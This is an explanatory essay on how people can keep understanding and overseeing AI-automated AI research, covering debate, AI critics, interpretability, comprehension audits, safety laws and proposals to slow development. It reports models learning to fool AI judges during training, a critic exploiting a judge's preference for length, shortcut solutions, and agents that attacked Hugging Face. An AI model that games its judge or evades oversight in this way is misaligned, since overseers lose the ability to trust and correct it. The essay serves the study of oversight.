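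The 3SUM case shows that people can come to understand a machine's work, and that AI can help them. But the people in that case were experts with years of experience in closely related work, and several teams needed weeks to understand one algorithm. A company whose agents merge thousands of changes can't give each one that much attention. It also has a more practical reason than mathematicians to understand why something works. Unlike a proved theorem, which stays true, a training method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and people who know why it worked have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

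### What a computer can prove about code

In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof is in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote it or whether anybody understands it. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished their paper, an internal Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean, along with the earlier results they rely on.

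This kind of check catches mistakes that careful people miss. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) reports that a Lean proof exposed three errors in its draft. One involved a factor of 2, and the other two involved the smallest values that a statement covers. But the formal proof left out running times, which matter a great deal in a paper about faster algorithms. The Lean proof of Alman and Vassilevska Williams's results does cover them. A reader who learns that a computer has checked a result still needs to know exactly which statement it checked.

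The same problem would arise with the training filter. The specification might say that whenever the filter deletes a document, it must keep another with the same first 200 words. The flawed filter would meet that specification, and a computer could prove it. If the specification instead required the two documents to match almost entirely, the proof would fail and expose the flaw. With verification, people therefore need to understand the specification instead of the code. This still helps when the specification is much shorter than the code.

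A proof could also establish some facts about an experiment, such as that two training programs are identical except for the text they load. It couldn't show which text makes the better model, because people have to find that out by testing. The nearest substitutes for a proof check are weaker. People can repeat the experiment, have someone else write the code again from the description, or commit to the plan before seeing any results.

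*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of the last method. Claude agents wrote detailed plans from the author's designs, and the author reviewed each plan before the agents ran anything. The author also locked each plan with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash shows that nobody changed the plan to suit the results, but not that the agents' code followed the plan or that the plan was any good. The agents also did the close reading of individual answers.

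Checking every step doesn't show whether a method was sound either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. For example, a model can find a number by repeatedly halving the range it might lie in, without doing any of the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step is correct, so a tool that looks for wrong steps won't find any. When researchers used such a tool to look for shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged used one. The flawed filter was similar, since the agents measured its benefit correctly but had no good reason for the rule.

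### AI critics and debate

An AI critic points out flaws in another model's work, and a person or a weaker model decides whether the criticism is right. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Results were mixed, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little when the judge could already see all the evidence.

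A newer experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. Non-experts judged claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. They first chose one of two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

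Other participants questioned a single AI expert, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change well within chance. Asking an agent to explain its own work is similar, although the agent usually hasn't been told to defend a false answer. A single fluent explanation may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while an opposing explanation gives them something to compare it with.

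Still, the people who read debates were wrong more than 40% of the time. They were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Stronger models now exist, and the questions were about facts rather than code, so these results are weak evidence of how debate would work on a pull request.

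*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to that setting. Its experiments used programming and logic problems with known answers, and all the judges were AI models. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less of their own checking once a critic was added. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people with automation bias could easily fall into the same habit.

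In these tests, one critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps in practice because a single critique takes few resources. A critic of the training filter could name two deleted programs that share only a licence notice. A supervisor could open both and confirm the flaw without understanding the rest of the code. A criticism such as "this rule may hurt diversity" would be much harder to check.

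Debate can also change what models learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the true answers.

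But the critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but also left less room for explanations that a judge might need. The researchers think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. Nobody has shown that a similar limit would protect human judges from a more persuasive critic.

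Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses debate or a similar protocol in production. The AI code reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI work in a similar but simpler way, with one critic and no opponent to challenge it.

### Training models to write work that others can check

A company can train the model to explain itself more clearly instead of adding a critic. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a game between a strong model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover sometimes tried to convince the verifier of a right answer and sometimes of a wrong one, and the verifier learned to tell which was which. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time.

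The game aims for a verifier that accepts every correct solution the prover gives (completeness) and never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the argument for it (soundness). But the solutions that were easier to follow were more often wrong. On school mathematics problems, the prover reached about 60% accuracy, while a model trained only to be correct reached 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax".

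Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss in accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that a weaker model can check, while keeping the same final answer. The solver's accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained to do both reached only 22.3%. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow, so the evidence on human understanding still comes mainly from 2024.

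Training the method also requires problems with known answers, which research decisions seldom have. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the original, even if the reasons differ. This hardly matters in mathematics, because any valid proof shows why a statement is true. But it could be misleading for the training filter, because a clear and sensible argument for the 200-word rule might have nothing to do with why the agent chose it.

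### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help with this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Researchers record a model's activations and look for patterns that go with a concept, such as deception. They can then look for the same pattern in other situations, or change it to test whether the model's behaviour changes. This test is important because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

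OpenAI and Anthropic already use such readings to monitor and test their models. The readings can reveal things that a model's answers leave out, but they are harder to interpret than a sentence.

Changing a model's internal activity is also imprecise. Carro and colleagues tried to give small open models a true or false belief by limiting their activity along a pattern extracted for that purpose. When the researchers combined this method with written instructions, the models' answers matched the intended belief 79% of the time. The internal change alone worked significantly less well, so the pattern evidently didn't capture everything that shaped the models' answers.

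Supervisors can also answer only some of their questions with interpretability. It might show whether an agent knew that the 200-word rule would delete unrelated programs. If the agent simply overlooked them, there would be no sign of deception to find. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing staff, but they set a low standard for knowledge of a model's internals because the whole industry has a limited understanding of them.

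### Whether people can trust an AI explanation of AI work

People who need AI to explain AI-made work need some way to tell whether the explanation is right. If they ask another AI system, they have to check that system's answer too. An explanation partly solves this problem when it includes something people can check for themselves. Agents helped Karingula and Lovett find their argument, but readers can check it by multiplying out the brackets, without trusting the agents. Lean can also check a proof without relying on AI, because its checker is ordinary software with fixed rules.

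Where neither is possible, people can question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats this as a version of an old idea in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. If each question has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the questions are independent, a false claim has about a 3% chance of surviving five. But a supervisor who has never thought about licence notices may miss the flaw in the training filter with every question, in which case asking five questions is little better than asking one. The paper's own model is more realistic because it allows for the person's mistakes and doesn't assume that rounds of questioning are independent.

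People could also compare explanations from several models, but models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but agreement between models is still weak evidence that they are right.

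Using different AI models together can still help. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

The other partial answer is to test AI help on work whose flaws people already know. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues needed the correct answers to the mathematics problems to see that their judge was failing. A company has no such answers for most of its research, but it could plant flaws like the 200-word rule in old projects and count how many its supervisors find with and without AI help. That would measure only how well the explanations expose kinds of flaw somebody has already thought of.

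## Rules and audits meant to keep people in a position to judge

AI explanations help only if people take the time to use them, and staff at a company rushing towards a release may not have that time. Researchers have proposed ways to measure oversight, test people's understanding, and delay development when they fail the test. Most of these proposals are new, and nobody has yet tried the most demanding ones.

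### Measuring oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI R&D. Many, such as the share of R&D spending that goes to computing power, track how far automation has gone. Three others would reveal more about oversight.

One audit could track how researchers spend their time, using software that looks at what is on their screens and sorts it into activities such as writing code, directing agents and reviewing what agents produce. If agents' output tripled while people still spent five hours a week on review, each hour of review would have to cover three times as much work. But the software can't tell whether someone is reading carefully or just has a window open, it misses any thinking people do away from their computers, and staff may object to being watched.

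Another metric is how often AI-made work turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. A company would take a random sample of pull requests, data analyses and records of monitored training runs. For each, it would note who reviewed it, how much AI helped, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. Chan and colleagues say this tracks the oversight gap directly, but they rate it among the hardest metrics to collect.

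The results could be misleading because reviewers tend to read risky changes most closely, so those changes may show more defects than the rest. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which changes get a close reading. It would still miss defects that nobody ever finds, so its records would list the flawed 200-word training filter as sound.

The easiest of the three to produce is a list of what agents may do without a person's approval, such as changing production code, starting training runs or deploying models. Companies have already made these decisions and would only have to write them down. If a company began letting agents start large training runs on their own, the next version of the list would show the change. However, the list gives only the official policy, and a person whose approval is required may approve everything without reading it. A short survey at each major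 decision, which Chan and colleagues also propose, could record what the AI contributed and what oversight anyone exercised.

Most of these metrics show a problem only after it has developed. The companies would also collect the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Bodkin and colleagues add that it is unclear how to respond to the numbers. For example, a drop in weekly review time from five hours to four may or may not mean that oversight has become inadequate. They want a test that people can fail, with consequences set in advance.

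### How a comprehension audit would work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a contribution would have to explain it to independent examiners. They define a contribution as work that changes the company's products or what the company believes, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests. The training filter would count as one.

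The auditors would need about the same expertise as the company's own specialists. They would work inside the company for months, following its code, experiments and planned releases. They would have a budget for a certain number of audits, and would pick some contributions at random and others for their importance or for warning signs, such as a team merging far more code with fewer review comments.

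Before telling the team about the audit, the auditors study the code, the design documents and the history of the work. They can drop a case at this stage if they find good evidence of understanding or little risk, but they have to write down why, and they can't drop cases from the random sample. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, so that its members don't have time to learn the work from scratch.

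The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They have to say if they learned something only after approving the work, because the auditors grade what people understood when they approved it. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it. The standard is highest for the design, the code and the reasons for decisions, and somewhat lower for results. Contributors don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does.

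Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they had Claude write and then edited. In one, a team has built a system that compares many training runs and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Before the audit, every change had gone through review and every automated test had passed. The team lead explains the design well and says that runs that stop early don't count. An auditor asks to see this in the code, but the code gives an unfinished run the median score on any test it missed, so it could beat runs that finished. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails.

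In the other case, an engineer got a strange test result, reran the test and reported only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run but knows what happened, what might have caused it and why nobody investigated further. The team passes, but the auditors recommend more rigorous analysis. Such audits test understanding rather than the quality of the science, so a team could pass while doing fairly poor research.

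The supervisor of the training filter would probably fail an audit. An auditor might ask which documents could start the same way without being copies, and the supervisor's one-page summary would not include the answer.

A team can pass, pass conditionally with a deadline for improvement, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. A company that can't get the right people to the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place.

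The pause for the training filter would cover any model trained on the filtered text. An audit before the core training run might delay it by a few days, while a failure afterwards could hold up a model that took months to train. Auditors would therefore do the most good by looking at such changes early.

Under the proposal, if the expert on an important system leaves, the people who keep building on it have about two months to show that they understand it. This rule addresses Naur's worry that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up.

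### How many audits a company would need

Suppose a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick contributions at random. Each audit then has a chance of 1 − *f* of ending in a pass, and the chance that all *n* audits do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have at least a chance *d* of finding one failure, the auditors need

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *d*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up

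If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, they need *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01 audits, rounded up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the numbers for failure rates of 5% and above, and the row for 1% is calculated with the same formula.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
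|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would be enough to notice that many of a company's staff had lost track of their work, but they would reveal much less about rare gaps. Even if all 17 teams passed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%, with 95% confidence. Random audits would also probably miss any particular contribution, such as the filter, unless a warning sign led the auditors to it.

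The formula assumes that the auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they caught only half the cases, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Nobody knows how many cases they would catch, because no company has tried a comprehension audit.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading company, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months, for a total of about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 per audit. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting time spent training the auditors and giving them access to its systems. That is very little for a large AI company. The pilot wouldn't have the power to stop anything. A binding version would burden the company much more, mainly by delaying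 releases.

The pilot would show whether auditors can prepare in the time available and whether two of them, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time, but it might not show whether the audits work. If everyone passed, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that they couldn't tell which from the pilot. One way to find out would be to include a few people who had no part in the work and see whether the auditors noticed.

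### Objections to comprehension audits

People could cram for the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and someone who crams successfully does at least understand the work by the end. But the audit would then give the false impression that people understand the unaudited work equally well. Teams might also learn which questions auditors tend to ask and have an agent prepare a briefing on every contribution. Such a briefing might be enough to answer the first round of questions, so the audit's value would depend heavily on how well the auditors followed up.

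A more serious worry is that companies would use audits to find someone to blame. A person who supervises dozens of agents under a tight deadline can't understand everything they make, and it would be unfair to punish that person for a workload that managers chose. Bodkin and colleagues therefore hold the whole team responsible and want companies to keep failures out of performance reviews. That may be hard to enforce when a failed audit has just delayed an important release and everyone knows who couldn't answer the auditors.

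The auditors may not be independent either. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor who loses access to one loses much of the available work. Managers could put pressure on internal auditors. The strongest protection would be a law that required outside audits and didn't let companies choose their auditors, but that would take much longer to arrange than a pilot.

Competition could weaken the audits even if the auditors were honest. A company that stops a release after a failed audit loses time to its rivals, so it has a reason to lower the standard or choose less important work to audit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also compete on safety and don't want to lose track of their own systems. This reply has some support, since OpenAI did hold back a model that fell short of its safety standards. But that model had shown problems in tests. If a model looked fine,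 a company would probably find it harder to hold it back just because three engineers couldn't explain part of its training data.

Finally, human understanding may become unnecessary if AI systems can reliably check each other's work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that a company should have to make a strong case that this is safe before relying on it. That seems reasonable for now, since AI reviewers still miss bugs and may share the blind spots of the models they review.

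### A minimum level of understanding

An audit needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It depends on the job and consists of three abilities: finding errors in AI output that looks plausible, working out the reasoning behind that output without the AI's help when something goes wrong, and recognising when the work should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another.

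This doesn't require people to do all the work by hand. A programmer could forget the details of a programming language and still be above the threshold, as long as they knew what the program must always do, how it can fail and why it is designed the way it is. To test this, Lin and colleagues suggest planting a bug for the person to diagnose, or asking them to trace the cause of a past incident. The person must work without AI, to show whether they could still reason if it were unavailable or wrong. Lin and colleagues say a sign that a programmer has fallen below the threshold is that they debug by handing the problem back to the AI. By that standard, the OpenAI researcher who saw no choice but to ask a second agent about the first one's output might already be below it.

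Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often collapses suddenly. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for what people don't know, and their loss of understanding becomes visible only when something unusual happens. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators who rarely practise. But Lin and colleagues support it only with an argument and earlier research on related problems, not with measurements showing that a sharp threshold exists or where it lies. Understanding might just as well decline gradually, with each further loss making a few more kinds of mistake hard to catch.

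The two proposals differ most in what happens after a failure. Bodkin and colleagues would stop the release, whereas Lin and colleagues would change the job. An employer could automate less of the work, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it. If none of this is possible, Lin and colleagues think accountability should move to whoever designed the job. Their approach deals with the problem of blame better than a promise not to punish anyone. It is less useful for keeping a badly understood model out of use, and Lin and colleagues say their threshold "is not a regulatory proposal."

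They also warn that people will turn such checks into a formality if their employer rewards speed. Someone who has to state their assumptions before every request to an agent will soon paste in the same sentence each time. They suggest asking specific questions, and only when the work is new, uncertain or important.

### Where people already have to prove their understanding

Other industries have tested people in this way for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires anyone who operates a reactor's controls to hold a personal licence. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test. Once licensed, they must repeat the operating test every year and take a written examination at least every two years. Repeating the tests matters because, as Bainbridge observed, people lose skills they don't use. American pilots have to answer an examiner's questions as well as fly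 the aircraft.

These examples show that an industry can make its staff prove what they know and still function. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that reactors rest on well-understood principles, and AI models do not. Reactors also change slowly, so one examination can cover what an operator needs to know for a long time, whereas an AI company's code changes every day. A licence could show that an engineer is good at finding errors in general, but not that they understand the filter an agent wrote last night.

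A newer example is STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, which requires every paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Each author can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and name their authors.

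By November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. The video rule didn't prevent this increase, though that may not have been its aim, and the number might have been higher without it. A video is also a weaker test than an audit, because an author can rehearse it or read out an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. But it takes far less work than a 45-hour audit, so the conference can require one for every paper.

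### What companies and laws require today

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), comparing it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

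In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a limited range of work. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators are probably best placed to run comprehension audits, since they already have much of the access they would need. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing what staff understand. Both companies also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certification covers whether management processes exist and doesn't assess whether anyone understands the work.

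The companies' own safety policies don't fill this gap, because a company could stay below all of their thresholds while its staff understood less every month. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it said in November it had met, concerns how fast AI improves. According to Chan and colleagues, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could greatly speed up AI development.

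The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other law to requiring understanding. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. The Act doesn't specify how much overseers must understand, and it doesn't require them to pass a test. Both articles cover overseeing a finished product in use, which is a different task from understanding how it was built.

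Three American states have passed laws aimed at the leading AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It is the most relevant of the three to AI R&D. As Chan and colleagues note, developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could mention comprehension audits in that description, but the law doesn't require it to.

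New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

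None of these laws requires proof that the people who build AI systems understand them. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published set of rules for leading AI developers that makes such proof a condition for continuing. The most practical way to add such a requirement may be for a company to promise comprehension audits in its safety framework. If the Illinois auditors check whether companies keep their promises, they would have to check that one too.

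### Proposals to slow development

Slower development could give people more time to understand what they are building. Amodei argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models because AI now speeds up its own development so much that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His second reason is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could be able to take over the entire internet.

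Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about how alignment fails from today's models, unlike those of 2023.

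In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) suggested that a law should include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement." A limit that applies only near full automation might come too late to protect people's understanding, because they can lose track of most of the work long before AI does all of it.

Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word pieces, where the model gave the *i*th one a probability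 of *p*ᵢ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it gave each one a probability of one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so lower numbers are better.

This would give companies one number to agree on. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. That would be unfortunate, because models also learn to exploit flawed scoring rules during reinforcement learning.

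Another proposal, from Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, includes a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI R&D. Bodkin and colleagues mention the delay only briefly, but it could help with the problem of lost understanding by giving people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

Many people doubt that a slowdown will happen. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's own conditions make an agreement with China harder to reach. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's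 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued training could take the lead. Countries have verified other arms agreements, but only after decades of building the methods and the trust. Anthropic thinks that if one company paused alone, it would mostly change who is in front. This is a fair point about the race as a whole, though it also suits a company that wants to keep developing AI.

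Alberto notes that some readers saw Amodei's first essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads other companies to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes a leading company can also draw others towards safer practices. Altman's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators is some evidence for that belief. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so the promise doesn't show that rivals would also slow down if Anthropic did.

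Outlook India reports that Elon Musk expects research to continue at the same pace, with companies perhaps withholding new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could reduce misuse, but it would not improve understanding inside the companies, which would still use the new models to build the next ones.

A slowdown would have to be large to stop people's understanding from shrinking. In the earlier illustrative model, people understand 13% of the work after four six-month rounds. If each round took a year and people kept learning at the same pace, they would understand 27% after four rounds. The share would stop falling only if each round took about 23 months, nearly four times as long.

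People would also have to spend the extra time learning about their systems, and none of these proposals requires this. A company could obey a speed limit and have its staff use the time to start more agents. Comprehension audits would instead let a company move as fast as its people could explain what they were building. If better tools helped them understand more, the company could go faster without anyone renegotiating a limit.
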